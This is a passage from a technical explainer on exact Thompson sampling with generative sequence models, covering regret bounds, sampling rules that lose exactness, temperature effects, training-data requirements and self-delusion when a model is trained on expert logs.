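6. At every step, the agent fills in all the missing entries one at a time. It samples each from the model's prediction given that arm's prior information, the arm's real outcomes and the outcomes it has already generated for that arm.
7. The agent takes the arm with the highest average in the completed table, using the same tie-breaking rule that defines A*, and generates a new table at the next step.

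If all seven premises hold, then for every step t, every arm a and every history that can occur,

$$\mathbb{P}(A_t = a \mid H_{t-1}) = \mathbb{P}(A^* = a \mid H_{t-1}),$$

so the agent is an exact Thompson sampler.

The proof uses premise 1 about the model, premises 2 to 4 about the data, and premises 5 to 7 about how the agent uses the model. By premises 1 and 2, the model's prediction is correct after every sequence of outcomes that can occur. The agent may have seen an arm's outcomes at scattered steps, such as 2 and 5, while the model learned to predict the third outcome from the first two. These predictions are the same under exchangeability, so the agent can put the real outcomes first and generate the rest after them. Independence lets it fill in each row separately. The cancellation above relies on premise 5. Generating entries as in premise 6 then gives an exact posterior sample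 by Lemma 3, and choosing as in premise 7 gives probability matching by Lemma 4.

In the coin example, the model's prior information is the label "A" or "B". It always predicts 0.5 given "B" and predicts (s + 1)/(n + 2) given "A". The premises are stated without reference to a prior over θ, a posterior or a particular network architecture.

The premises are sufficient, but some are stronger than necessary. Cai and colleagues state Lemmas 3 and 4 for any joint distribution over the table. An agent that could sample any entry given any set of other entries would need neither exchangeability nor independence. The argument assumes both because a left-to-right model of a single arm provides only some of these conditional distributions.

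### How much reward exact Thompson sampling can lose

Probability matching on its own says nothing about reward, but it leads to a bound on Bayesian regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues state that the regret per step of the exact algorithm is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}| \log |\mathcal{A}|}{2T}}.$$

With 10 arms, this is 0.152 at 500 steps and 0.015 at 50,000. Four times as many steps halve the bound.

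The proof comes from Russo and Van Roy, who compare what the agent loses at each step with what it learns. They measure learning by the entropy of the best arm,

$$H(A^*) = -\sum_a \mathbb{P}(A^* = a) \log \mathbb{P}(A^* = a),$$

which is zero when the agent knows the best arm and log |A| when all the arms are equally likely to be best. The information gain $I_t$ is the expected fall in this entropy from the choice and outcome at step t. The gains over all the steps can't add up to more than the entropy at the start, because entropy is never negative. Let $r_t$ be the expected regret at step t, given the history. The information ratio is $r_t^2 / I_t$. If it is small, the agent can lose a lot at one step only by learning a lot about which arm is best.

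For Thompson sampling the ratio is at most |A|/2. To see why, write $\mathbb{P}_t$ and $\mathbb{E}_t$ for probabilities and expectations given the history. The best arm's expected reward is an average over arms with weights $\mathbb{P}_t(A^* = a)$, and the agent's is an average with weights $\mathbb{P}_t(A_t = a)$. Probability matching makes the two sets of weights equal, so the averages combine:

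$$r_t = \sum_a \mathbb{P}_t(A^* = a)\left(\mathbb{E}_t[R_t^{(a)} \mid A^* = a] - \mathbb{E}_t[R_t^{(a)}]\right).$$

Each bracket is the amount by which learning that arm a is best would raise its expected reward. If that amount is large, arm a's outcome must be informative about whether a is best. Pinsker's inequality implies that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two means is at most half the KL divergence between the two distributions. The information gain is a weighted sum of such divergences. Under probability matching, the agent plays each arm with the probability that the arm is best, so it collects this information. Combining the terms with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $r_t^2 \le (|\mathcal{A}|/2)\, I_t$.

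After the first success on A, for example, the agent expects a reward of 2/3 from A's next toss. If it knew A was the best arm, it would expect 4/5. The expected regret at step 2 is therefore 5/6 × (4/5 − 2/3) = 1/9. The information gain is 0.183 nats, so the ratio is 0.067, far below the limit of 1 for two arms.

A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz adds up the steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{I_t}\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{2}\, T\, H(A^*)}.$$

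Since H(A*) is at most log |A|, dividing by T gives the bound.

The limit on the total information gain holds for every agent, but the limit on the ratio doesn't. An agent that always plays B has an infinite ratio, because it gains no information about A while its regret per step approaches 1/8 as the horizon grows.

Russo and Van Roy assumed that the outcomes at different steps were independent draws from one unknown distribution. Bubeck, Dekel and colleagues (2015) found in *Bandit Convex Optimization* that the analysis extends, essentially unchanged, to any joint distribution over the whole sequence. They studied an adversary that can pick an arbitrary sequence of loss functions in advance, and turned this into a Bayesian problem with arbitrary dependence between rounds. The extension works because the bound on $r_t$ concerns a single step, and summing over steps only requires that A*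 be the same unknown quantity throughout. An arm's outcomes may therefore drift or depend on one another, as long as the agent chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best arm for the whole table.

Without stationarity, however, low regret may mean less. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 in the first half of the steps and 0 in the second, while another does the opposite. Each averages 0.5, so an agent that averages 0.5 per step has no regret, even though an agent that started with the first arm and switched halfway would average 1.

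The bound grows with the number of arms because a good arm can be hard to find. Bubeck and colleagues give an extreme example in which one point between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly, has a loss of 0 and every other point has a loss of 1. Any player will almost surely never pick that point.

For the three-step coin, the bound is 0.481 per step, while the actual Bayesian regret, calculated over all histories, is 0.141 per step. The best policy, which plays A first, stays with it after a success and switches to B after a failure, has a regret of 0.111. Exact Thompson sampling is therefore not optimal, even with a perfect model. Russo and Van Roy describe it as a heuristic for problems where calculating the optimal strategy would take too long.

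### Arms that prior information rules out

A news site may have thousands of candidate articles and too few readers to try them all, but headlines may show that most of the articles have little chance of being the best. In each round, an exact Thompson sampler plays an arm with its posterior probability of being best. Averaged over possible histories, that probability equals the arm's probability of being best given the prior information alone. The expected number of plays over T rounds is therefore T times this prior probability, which is less than one if the probability is below 1/T.

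In Corollary 5, Cai and colleagues turn this into a tighter bound. Let S(Z) be the set of arms whose probability of being best, given the prior information, is above 1/T. The regret per step is at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}| - \mathbb{E}|S(Z)|}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}|S(Z)| \log |\mathcal{A}|}{2T}}.$$

The first term covers problems in which an arm outside S(Z) is best. Each such arm has probability at most 1/T of being best, and the regret is at most 1 at each of T steps, so each arm adds at most 1 to the total regret. The second term comes from applying the information-ratio argument only to the arms in S(Z).

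Suppose there are 1,000 arms and 10,000 steps, and the headlines always leave 20 plausible arms. The general bound is 0.588 per step, while the refined bound is 0.098 + 0.083 = 0.181. The algorithm is the same in both cases. It avoids the other 980 arms because they are rarely the best in a generated table, so it needs no separate screening rule.

Prior information can also lower the bound without ruling out any arm. The bound proved above depends on H(A*), which is at most log |A|. If one of ten arms has a 90% chance of being best and the other nine split the remaining 10% equally, the entropy is 0.545 nats instead of 2.303, which roughly halves the bound.

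*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to problems where the agent sees new information before each choice, such as details about the current reader. The best action can differ between readers, so the agent compares policies, rules that assign an action to each reader. It generates the missing outcomes and the future readers' details, finds the best-fitting policy for the completed data, and applies that policy to the current reader. The designer decides what "best-fitting" means and can include limits on resources or fairness requirements.

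With a perfect model, the regret bound has the same form as before, but it now uses the entropy of the chosen policy's actions for the T readers, given the readers' details and the prior information. The set of policies can be infinite, because only the policies' actions for those T readers affect the bound. The bound assumes that the agent knows the distribution of readers' details, which a site could estimate from past visitors even without records of what they clicked.

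## Ways of using a perfect model that lose exactness

An exact minimiser gives every possible next outcome its true probability. The agent still has to turn those probabilities into choices, and several natural ways of doing so are not Thompson sampling. The worked examples in this section use a perfect model, so every error comes from how the agent uses it.

### Two coins with the same next toss

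The earlier pair of coins, one fair and one that always lands on the same unknown side, appears in *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for joint predictions. A marginal prediction covers one outcome, and a joint prediction covers several outcomes together. Both coins have a 1/2 chance of heads on the next toss, but over three tosses they look very different:

| Heads in three tosses | Fair coin | One-sided coin |
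| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, consider an agent choosing between a fair coin and a one-sided coin, which is equally likely to land heads every time or tails every time. To get the most heads, the agent should toss the one-sided coin first, then keep tossing it if it shows heads and switch to the fair coin if it shows tails. Over 100 tosses this gives 74.75 heads on average, while the fair coin alone gives 50. An agent that considers only the next toss has no reason to prefer either coin.

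The penalty for using only marginal predictions can grow with the number of actions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a bandit in which all actions but one are known to be fair coins, and the last action always pays 0 or always pays 1, with equal probability. Exact Thompson sampling tries the last action half the time until it has seen the result. Over a long problem, it loses a total of 0.5 relative to the action with the highest expected reward, however many actions there are. An agent that sees only marginal predictions has to guess at random, so it loses a quarter of the number of actions, or 25 if there are 100. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that accurate joint predictions are enough for a variant of Thompson sampling to perform nearly as well as possible in bandit problems, while accurate marginal predictions are not enough.

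A perfect sequence model contains the joint prediction, but the agent can recover it only by conditioning each generated outcome on those it has already generated.

### Five uses of the same predictions

Return to the coin with three steps, after A's first toss. The table gives the probability that the agent plays A next.

| What the agent does with the model | After a success | After a failure |
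| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples one next reward for A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Samples both missing tosses independently | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Takes A's predicted mean | 1 | 0 |
| Fills in the likeliest outcome each time | 1 | 0 |
| Samples both tosses, the second given the first | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Only the last row is exact Thompson sampling. In the first row, the agent compares a single sampled payoff of 0 or 1 with B's 0.5, so it plays A with the model's predicted probability of success. In the second row, it draws both tosses with a success chance of 2/3 because it never adds the first draw to the record. It then plays B only if both draws fail, which has probability 1/9. The true probability of two failures is 1/6, because a failure on the second toss should lower the predicted chance of success on the third from 2/3 to 1/2.

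Mittal and colleagues calculate that drawing future outcomes independently from a perfect model lowers the expected log-probability of the real future by the mutual information between those outcomes, which measures how much they reveal about each other. The reduction is 0.031 nats for A's last two tosses, 2 log 2 (1.386 nats) for three tosses of the one-sided coin, and zero for the fair coin. The model's own predictive loss does not change, because it scores each prediction given the real earlier outcomes.

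Variances show which way each method errs. Suppose an arm's rewards have an unknown mean, with posterior variance σ², and independent noise with variance τ². The quantity that the agent compares across arms then has the following variance:

- σ² + τ² for one sampled reward;
- σ² + τ²/m for the average of m rewards, each conditioned on the earlier ones;
- (σ² + τ²)/m for the average of m independent draws.

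As the agent gathers data, the epistemic variance σ² shrinks towards zero, but the noise variance τ² does not. An agent that samples one reward therefore keeps choosing at random long after it has learned everything useful. Averaging a large number m of independent draws removes the epistemic variance along with the noise, so the agent compares predicted means and acts greedily.

Both faults lose a lot of reward over a long run of the coin problem. An agent that samples one reward still plays B on 40% of steps after it knows that A succeeds 60% of the time, for an average loss of 0.04 per step. Averaged over all coins, its long-run loss is 1/24, or about 0.042 per step. A greedy agent that breaks ties in favour of A drops A for good the first time failures outnumber successes, because playing B gives it no information about A. If A's success rate is 0.6, this happens with probability 2/3.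 Averaged over all coins, the greedy agent's long-run loss is 0.028 per step. For exact Thompson sampling, the bound on regret per step is 0.026 at 1,000 steps and keeps falling.

Over three steps, however, the greedy policy with ties going to A is the best policy and has lower regret than exact Thompson sampling. An inexact method can thus earn more reward when there is little time left to use information gained by exploring.

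Filling in the most likely outcomes can be worse than being greedy. If an arm succeeds with a known probability of 0.4 and the alternative always pays 0.3, every generated outcome for the first arm is a failure, so the agent takes the alternative despite its lower mean. Generating many tables and taking the arm that wins most often also breaks the probability matching. After a success, A wins 5/6 of the tables, so with enough tables the agent would practically always play it. An agent that keeps using its first table also loses exactness. If that table favours A, the agent will play A again even after a failure, when the right probability is 1/6.

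### The experiment on alternative uses

Cai and colleagues used a single trained network to compare such rules on artificial arms whose success rates come from the mixture of two Beta distributions mentioned earlier. The network was not a perfect model, but all the rules used it, so differences in regret came from the rules. Two of the rules were a greedy rule and a variant that picks a random arm on 10% of steps. The other three were sampling one reward per arm, averaging 500 independent draws, and averaging 500 draws each conditioned on the earlier ones.

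Sampling one reward led to regret that grew linearly with the number of steps, because of "endless randomized exploration". Independent draws behaved like the greedy rule and did poorly in the long run because the agent stopped collecting the data it needed. Conditioning each draw on the earlier ones avoided both problems.

Cai and colleagues attribute the single-reward rule to Garnelo and colleagues (2018), Müller and colleagues (2022), and Nguyen and Grover (2022), who proposed neural networks for predicting outcomes from a set of examples. Elsewhere they also credit Hollmann and colleagues (2025) and Hegselmann and colleagues (2023), although Mittal and colleagues describe the Hegselmann paper as a study of one-step prediction on tabular data, which is different from a rule for choosing actions.

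According to Cai and colleagues, the papers that used the rule tested it on problems with almost no reward noise, which would hide the fault. For the one-sided coin, for example, one generated toss determines the whole row, so sampling one reward is exact Thompson sampling. Clicks on news articles are much noisier, since many readers don't click even on a popular article.

Mittal and colleagues proved that the single-reward rule can have linear regret even when only one arm is uncertain. In their example, that arm's rewards follow a normal distribution and the other arm's reward is always zero. They also ran 1,000 problems of 100 steps each with two arms whose rewards were normally distributed, training one transformer per arm. Generating whole sequences gave up to 60% less regret than the single-reward rule.

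### Sampling temperature

Software that samples from language models often rescales each prediction by a temperature, written κ here:

$$\hat p_\kappa(y) \propto \hat p(y)^{1/\kappa}.$$

A temperature κ of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely outcomes, and in the limit as κ approaches zero the sampler always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures move the prediction towards equal probabilities. For a binary outcome, applying temperature κ raises the odds to the power 1/κ.

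After one success on A, the odds of another are 2 to 1. At temperature κ = 1/2 they become 4 to 1, and the agent plays A with probability 0.9 instead of 5/6. At κ = 2 the probability is 0.793. In this example, exploration appears to increase with temperature.

That intuition fails over longer rows, because the generated outcomes feed back into the predictions. Starting with no tosses, three generated outcomes should all agree with probability 1/2, but they do so with probability 0.72 at κ = 1/2 and 0.37 at κ = 2. A low temperature amplifies any early imbalance, so a very long generated row consists almost entirely of successes or almost entirely of failures. A high temperature pulls the row's average towards 1/2. If B always gave a reward of 0.6, an exact Thompson sampler on a long problem would begin by playing A about 40% of the time. At κ = 2, nearly all of the agent's generated rows would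 average close to 0.5, so it would hardly ever try A, and raising the temperature would almost eliminate exploration.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the step-by-step method myopic because it doesn't give the distribution from rescaling the probabilities of whole sequences. The two differ even for A's two missing tosses. At κ = 1/2, rescaling the four possible completions directly makes A the best arm with probability 0.917, while rescaling each toss gives 0.9. The step-by-step method also doesn't always find the most likely sequence as the temperature approaches zero.

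*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) found a similar reversal in the entropy of whole sequences. In its example with binary outcomes, lowering the temperature first reduces the entropy, then increases it, and then reduces it again. This can happen when early outcomes determine how uncertain later ones are, because a lower temperature may favor early outcomes that leave the later ones more uncertain.

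Rescaling the probabilities of whole sequences would not restore exactness either. Exact posterior sampling requires the true conditional probabilities, so in general the agent must sample at temperature 1.

### What the sample is a sample of

An agent can sample correctly and still match a different probability from the one its designer intended. An agent that fills in the table samples which arm is best over T steps, whereas classical Thompson sampling draws the latent parameter.

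For the coin, the earlier formula (3T + 1)/(4T) comes from counting successes. Before any tosses, A's total number of successes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. A total of k makes a first success k/T likely, so after one success the probability of a total of k is 2k/(T(T + 1)). Adding up the totals above T/2 gives, for odd T,

$$\mathbb{P}(A \text{ is best}) = 1 - \frac{T - 1}{4T} = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4T}.$$

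The probability falls from 5/6 at three steps to 4/5 at five and 0.7525 at 101. As the horizon grows, it approaches 3/4, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 1/2. This limit follows from a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. The theorem implies that drawing a latent parameter from the posterior is equivalent to generating infinitely many future outcomes, each conditioned on all the earlier ones, and then calculating the parameter from the completed data. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) builds a method of statistical inference on this theorem.

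The second way works because of the martingale property: a belief, averaged over the model's own predicted future data, equals the present belief. After one success, the coin rule predicts 2/3. The next toss will change this to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or to 1/2 with probability 1/3, and

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Generating data therefore changes the prediction but, on average, moves it neither up nor down. Doob showed that such a sequence of predictions converges to a limit. The limiting rate differs from run to run, and across runs these rates follow the posterior.

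Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with a mean of 2. With a standard normal prior, the posterior mean was 1.84. They repeatedly generated 1,000 further observations and recalculated the mean each time. The distribution of these means was very close to the posterior, which has a standard deviation of about 0.30.

A designer can also drop the prior and specify only a rule for predicting the next outcome. The designer uses the rule to generate a long future, then calculates the quantity of interest from it. The distribution of that quantity over repeated runs is called the martingale posterior. The predictions have to converge, and it is sufficient that the rule satisfies the martingale property for every possible outcome, which is a weaker requirement than exchangeability. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that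 if the predictions do come from an exchangeable distribution, the martingale posterior is the same as the ordinary Bayesian one. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) reports that later work has extended the approach to time series, quantile regression and mixture models.

A sampler with the martingale property is exact only if its predictions are also the true ones for the task distribution. The Bayesian bootstrap, an example Fong and colleagues discuss, has the martingale property. It predicts each outcome with probability equal to its frequency so far and adds every generated outcome to the record. If the record is a single success, it predicts successes forever, so an agent using it would always play A, which is wrong for coins with uniformly distributed rates.

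Bradley Efron's ordinary bootstrap starts from the same frequencies but never updates them as it resamples. Fong and colleagues call this the key difference between the two bootstraps, and it is also the difference between the second and last rows of the table of uses above. Efron's method answers a different but legitimate question about how much an estimate would vary from one dataset to another.

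### How much the choice of target matters

Fong and colleagues note that if a population has N members, stopping the generation at N gives the correct uncertainty about it. An arm with T entries is such a population, so a finite table is not merely an approximation to an infinite one.

Regret against the best row average is the stricter standard, because the arm with the best row average collects at least as much over the table as the arm with the best underlying rate. The earlier bound from Cai and colleagues on the gap between the two targets also holds in the other direction, so over a long horizon the best arm for the table has nearly the best underlying rate. The bound covers problems where the arms are almost tied, so it can be very loose. On the coin, an agent that knew θ and always played the better arm would fall short of the best row by 1/8 of a reward in total, at any odd horizon.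 At 1,001 steps this is 0.000125 per step, compared with a bound of 0.074.

At three steps, sampling θ from the posterior gives a slightly higher regret per step (0.148) than generating the table (0.141).

Neither version accounts for how much time remains to use new information. Suppose the agent played A successfully at step 1 and B at step 2. Two of A's entries are still missing, so at step 3, the last step, the generating agent plays B with probability 1/6, although B's expected reward is lower and nothing it learns can help any more. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) proposes a rule that explores less as the end approaches. It replaces an arm's sampled rate with the estimate the agent would form after seeing one fewer outcome than there are steps left. At the last step there are no such outcomes, so the rule uses the predicted mean and plays A, which is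 sensible but gives up probability matching by design.

### Stopping the generation early

To save computation, Cai and colleagues generated only 500 outcomes per arm in most of their experiments and used their average as the sampled mean reward. In the news-recommendation problem, with ten articles and 500 repetitions, this performed about as well as filling in the whole table. Generating shorter sequences led to higher regret, but beyond a certain length, generating more outcomes made a negligible difference.

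In the coin example, truncation changes the probability that the agent plays A. If the agent generates m outcomes after one success, with m odd, and averages only those, it plays A with probability (3m + 5)/(4m + 8). This probability is 2/3 for one outcome, the same as under the single-reward rule. It is 0.714 for five outcomes and 0.7495 for 499, quickly approaching 3/4, the probability for an agent that samples θ.

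Some of the single-reward rule's fault remains, however, because the average of 499 outcomes still contains noise that more real data won't remove. If A's rate is 0.51 and the agent has learned this almost perfectly, it will still play B about a third of the time. Each such mistake loses little reward because the arms are so close. Averaged over all coins, these mistakes reduce the reward by about 0.00025 per step in the long run.

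An agent could also include the real outcomes in the average, but the averages would then vary less than the posterior for θ. After 1,500 real tosses and 500 generated ones, they vary only about half as much. That is the right amount if the arm has 500 entries left to fill, but too little if it has 50,000.

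## What the training data must be like

A model with the lowest possible loss generates tables that are exact posterior samples only if the training sequences resemble the arms the agent will face and knowing how to continue those sequences is enough to fill in the agent's table. In most of the examples below, the model has the lowest possible loss on its training distribution, but the agent still gets the probabilities wrong.

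### Prefixes and scattered outcomes

During training, the model learns to predict an arm's next outcome from a prefix, which is all of that arm's earlier outcomes. The agent's real outcomes are usually scattered along the row, but exchangeability lets the agent treat them as a prefix.

The agent also chooses which entries to see, based on what it has already seen. Cai and colleagues show that if an arm's outcomes are listed in the order in which the agent sees or generates them, they have the same joint distribution as in time order. Whichever step comes first, its outcome has the same distribution as the outcome of step 1. Given that outcome, the outcomes of all the other steps have the same distribution as one another, so it doesn't matter which step comes next or why the agent picked it, as long as the agent used only outcomes earlier in the list and independent random numbers. The same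 argument applies to each later step in the list. For example, an agent might toss coin A again immediately after a success but wait ten steps after a failure. The next toss still succeeds with probability 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure.

This breaks down if the date matters. Suppose every reader clicks on a news story at step 1, after which the story either keeps all its readers or loses them all, with equal probability. Its row in a three-step table is 1, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0, and the alternative always pays 0.5. (The story goes stale whether or not the site shows it. If readers tired only of stories they had already seen, the agent's choices would change the outcome table, which the corollary also rules out.)

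The agent plays the alternative first, then shows the story at step 2 and gets a click. The row must be 1, 1, 1, so exact Thompson sampling plays the story with probability 1. A left-to-right model receives this click as if it were the story's first outcome. First outcomes are always clicks, so the click doesn't change the model's predictions. The model generates two more clicks or two non-clicks with equal probability, so the agent plays the story half the time. If the reader at step 2 hadn't clicked, the model would have received a history of probability zero, after which it could predict anything.

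Zhang and colleagues suggest optionally shuffling the outcomes within each training sequence. If the outcomes are exchangeable, this leaves their distribution unchanged and gives the model more examples. If they aren't, the model learns a different distribution. For the news story, the row 1, 1, 1 keeps its probability of 1/2, while 1, 0, 0 becomes three rows with probability 1/6 each. After one click, the model gives the good row a probability of 3/4, which is closer to the right answer than 1/2. Its predictions after a non-click are also no longer arbitrary, but it still can't take into account that the click came at step 2. An exact method would need a model that takes the time step of each outcome as input and can predict any entry from any others.

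The real outcomes must be exchangeable, but an approximate model's predictions need not be. Cai and colleagues use exchangeability only to show that the left-to-right loss is the right training target. An approximate model's predictions may differ slightly depending on whether it saw a success and then a failure or the reverse, and its excess loss already accounts for such errors.

When the agent sees details of each reader, exchangeability applies to pairs of reader and response. For example, if the agent knows that one reader is a football fan and the next isn't, it can't swap their responses to a football story. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the model each reader's details along with the response, put the observed pairs first, and generate each missing response given that reader's details. They also needed a new proof, because the earlier one relied on unobserved outcomes being exchangeable.

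### Arms that carry information about each other

Suppose one of two arms succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each arm is equally likely to be the best. The best arm is the one with the higher success rate, which almost always has the higher row average in a long table. After one success on arm 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that arm 1 is best.

An agent with a separate model for each arm gets a different answer. Taken alone, each arm has a rate of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the exact minimiser for single arms learns this perfectly. After the success, the rate in arm 1's generated row is 0.9 with probability 0.9. The agent hasn't tried arm 2, so that arm's generated rate is still 0.9 with probability 1/2. Over a long table, the four combinations are:

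| Rate of arm 1 | Rate of arm 2 | True probability | Probability with separate models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Half of the generated tables have two equally good or equally bad arms, which can't happen in the actual task. If the agent splits these ties evenly, it plays arm 1 with probability 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Further successes on arm 1 can't raise this above 0.75 until the agent tries arm 2. The agent will find the better arm eventually, but it has to play arm 2 to learn what it could have inferred from arm 1.

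A designer can't detect the problem from the training loss, because the excess loss for each arm is zero. The training loss leaves out the mutual information between the two rows, which approaches log 2 (0.693 nats) as the table gets longer. The designer would have to check whether arm 1's outcomes help to predict arm 2's. Here they do. After a success on arm 1, arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.18, while the separate model predicts 0.5.

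Cai and colleagues assume that both the prior information and the outcomes are independent across arms, which they consider reasonable in some domains, such as product recommendations. Zhang and colleagues require only that the outcomes be independent once the agent knows all the prior information and the readers' details. Two articles about the same storm would violate the first condition, but they could satisfy the second if the prior information included the current level of public interest in the storm.

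A single model of the whole table would take a list of arms and their outcomes and predict the next outcome of any arm from the whole list, so it would need neither version. Its training sequences would have to mix the arms in many different ways, because the agent might have five outcomes from one arm and none from the other.

### Logs with missing outcomes

The loss also assumes that each training sequence contains all T outcomes of an arm. Real logs contain only the outcomes of actions someone chose. A site that shows one of ten articles to each of 500 readers records 500 of the 5,000 possible outcomes.

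Cai and colleagues assume complete rows, and in their news experiment they simulate them. They took articles with at least 100 impressions from the Microsoft News Dataset and calculated each article's click rate. They then shifted the rates to centre on 0.5, keeping their order, and used them as the articles' success probabilities. The resulting rows are complete and exchangeable by construction. The experiment shows that a network can learn from headlines, but not how well the method works on real logs.

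For incomplete logs, Cai and colleagues suggest bootstrap filling, which means resampling an arm's recorded outcomes with replacement until its row is full. This changes the task distribution. Suppose the coins have uniformly distributed rates and the log has n tosses of each coin. The rates in the filled rows are then 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, all equally likely. After one success, the exact minimiser on these rows predicts another with probability

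$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3n}.$$

With one logged toss per coin, every filled row is constant, so the model predicts another success with certainty. With ten logged tosses, the predicted probability is 0.70, and with 100 it is 0.67, close to the correct 2/3. The error arises because resampling turns chance variation in each coin's few logged tosses into a permanent difference between coins.

Cai and colleagues also resample complete rows to get more training data and to promote exchangeability. The error for the coin after one success would be 0.0007 with 500 outcomes per row and 1/9 with three.

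Filling does more damage if the person or program that collected the log reacted to the outcomes. Suppose a logger tosses each coin up to three times but stops at the first failure. Half of the coins fail on the first toss, so their filled rows contain only failures. The average success rate in the filled rows is 7/18, or 0.389, so the model starts from that rate instead of 1/2.

In this case it is better to leave the gaps and calculate the loss only on the recorded tosses. Half of the first tosses succeed. After one success, 2/3 of the next tosses succeed, and after two, 3/4 do. These are the right predictions, because the logger used only recorded outcomes to decide whether to continue. But the log never contains a toss after a failure, so the loss doesn't determine the model's prediction for one, and an agent that continues after a failure will need that prediction.

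Leaving the gaps doesn't help if the logger used information that the log omits. Suppose half of a site's readers like a topic and click on an article about it with probability 0.8, and the rest click with probability 0.2. An editor who knows her readers shows the article only to those who like the topic. The logged click rate is 0.8, but an agent that shows the article to everyone will get 0.5. The readers' taste is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. More logs of the same kind would only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.8. Cai and colleagues list partly confounded data among the open problems for their method, and Zhang and colleagues leave data collected under an earlier decision rule to future work.

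### An expert who knows the answer

An agent can fail completely if its sequence model is trained on an expert's logs of alternating actions and outcomes instead of on outcome tables, even if the model has the lowest possible predictive loss. Such an agent samples its next action from the model's prediction of what the expert would do.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In world 1, arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, and in world 2 the rates are reversed. The expert knows which world it is in and always plays the better arm. Every log therefore contains only one arm, and half of the logs contain arm 1. The model with the lowest possible loss chooses between the arms at random on its first play and then always repeats that choice.

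| The agent's history | Thompson sampling plays arm 1 | The model plays arm 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arm 1 succeeded once | 0.6 | 1 |
| Arm 1 failed once | 0.4 | 1 |
| Arm 1 failed ten times in a row | 0.017 | 1 |

As before, "best" means having the higher success rate. The model's average reward stays at 0.5 per step however long it plays, while Thompson sampling's average approaches 0.6.

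The model correctly predicts what the expert would do. An expert who has played arm 1 and failed will always play it again, because the expert knew from the start that arm 1 was better. The agent picked arm 1 at random, without this information, but the model's input is the same in both cases. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. After training on an expert who always opens the prize box, the model opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 1/2.

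The earlier proof that an agent's choices don't affect the posterior assumed that the choice probabilities are the same for every table consistent with the history. The expert's choice probabilities violate this assumption because they are 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the logged actions reveal which world produced them.

An agent can condition on outcomes it has generated because they belong to an imagined table, which it discards before the next step. The model can likewise generate a whole expert log, including the actions, and the result is a valid sample of such logs. Conditioning on a generated action becomes a mistake when the agent carries out the action and real outcomes come back, because the real world doesn't change to fit the action.

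The expert doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the expert plays the better arm with probability q, independently at each step. Each play of arm 1 multiplies the model's odds in favour of world 1 by q/(1 − q), and a failure multiplies them by 2/3. If q is above 0.6, the model therefore gives arm 1 a higher probability after the agent plays it and fails than it did before.

Ortega and colleagues ran a version with five arms. The best arm succeeded with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert played the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Playing an arm multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any other arm, by 6. A failure divides those odds by only 3, so even a failed play doubles them. In two of three 20-round runs, the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of these, it played the same arm 19 times, although that arm succeeded only five times.

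Training a separate outcome model for each arm on the two-world logs wouldn't help either. Each arm's outcomes appear in the logs only when that arm is the better one, so the exact minimiser would predict success with probability 0.6 for both arms, regardless of what had happened before.

### Treating actions as interventions

The remedy is to update on the outcomes of the agent's actions but not on the fact that it chose them. In causal inference, do(a) means that someone set the action to a from outside, which cuts the usual link between the action and its causes. With θ for the world, a for the action and o for the outcome, the two ways of updating are

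$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen this action in world θ. After a failure on arm 1, the first formula weights world 1 by 1/2 × 1 × 0.4 and world 2 by 1/2 × 0 × 0.6, so it gives world 1 probability 1. The second weights them by 1/2 × 0.4 and 1/2 × 0.6, so it gives world 1 the correct probability of 0.4. Ortega and colleagues point out that people who work on control and reinforcement learning normally use the second formula without having to think about it, because they treat actions as inputs and not as random events.

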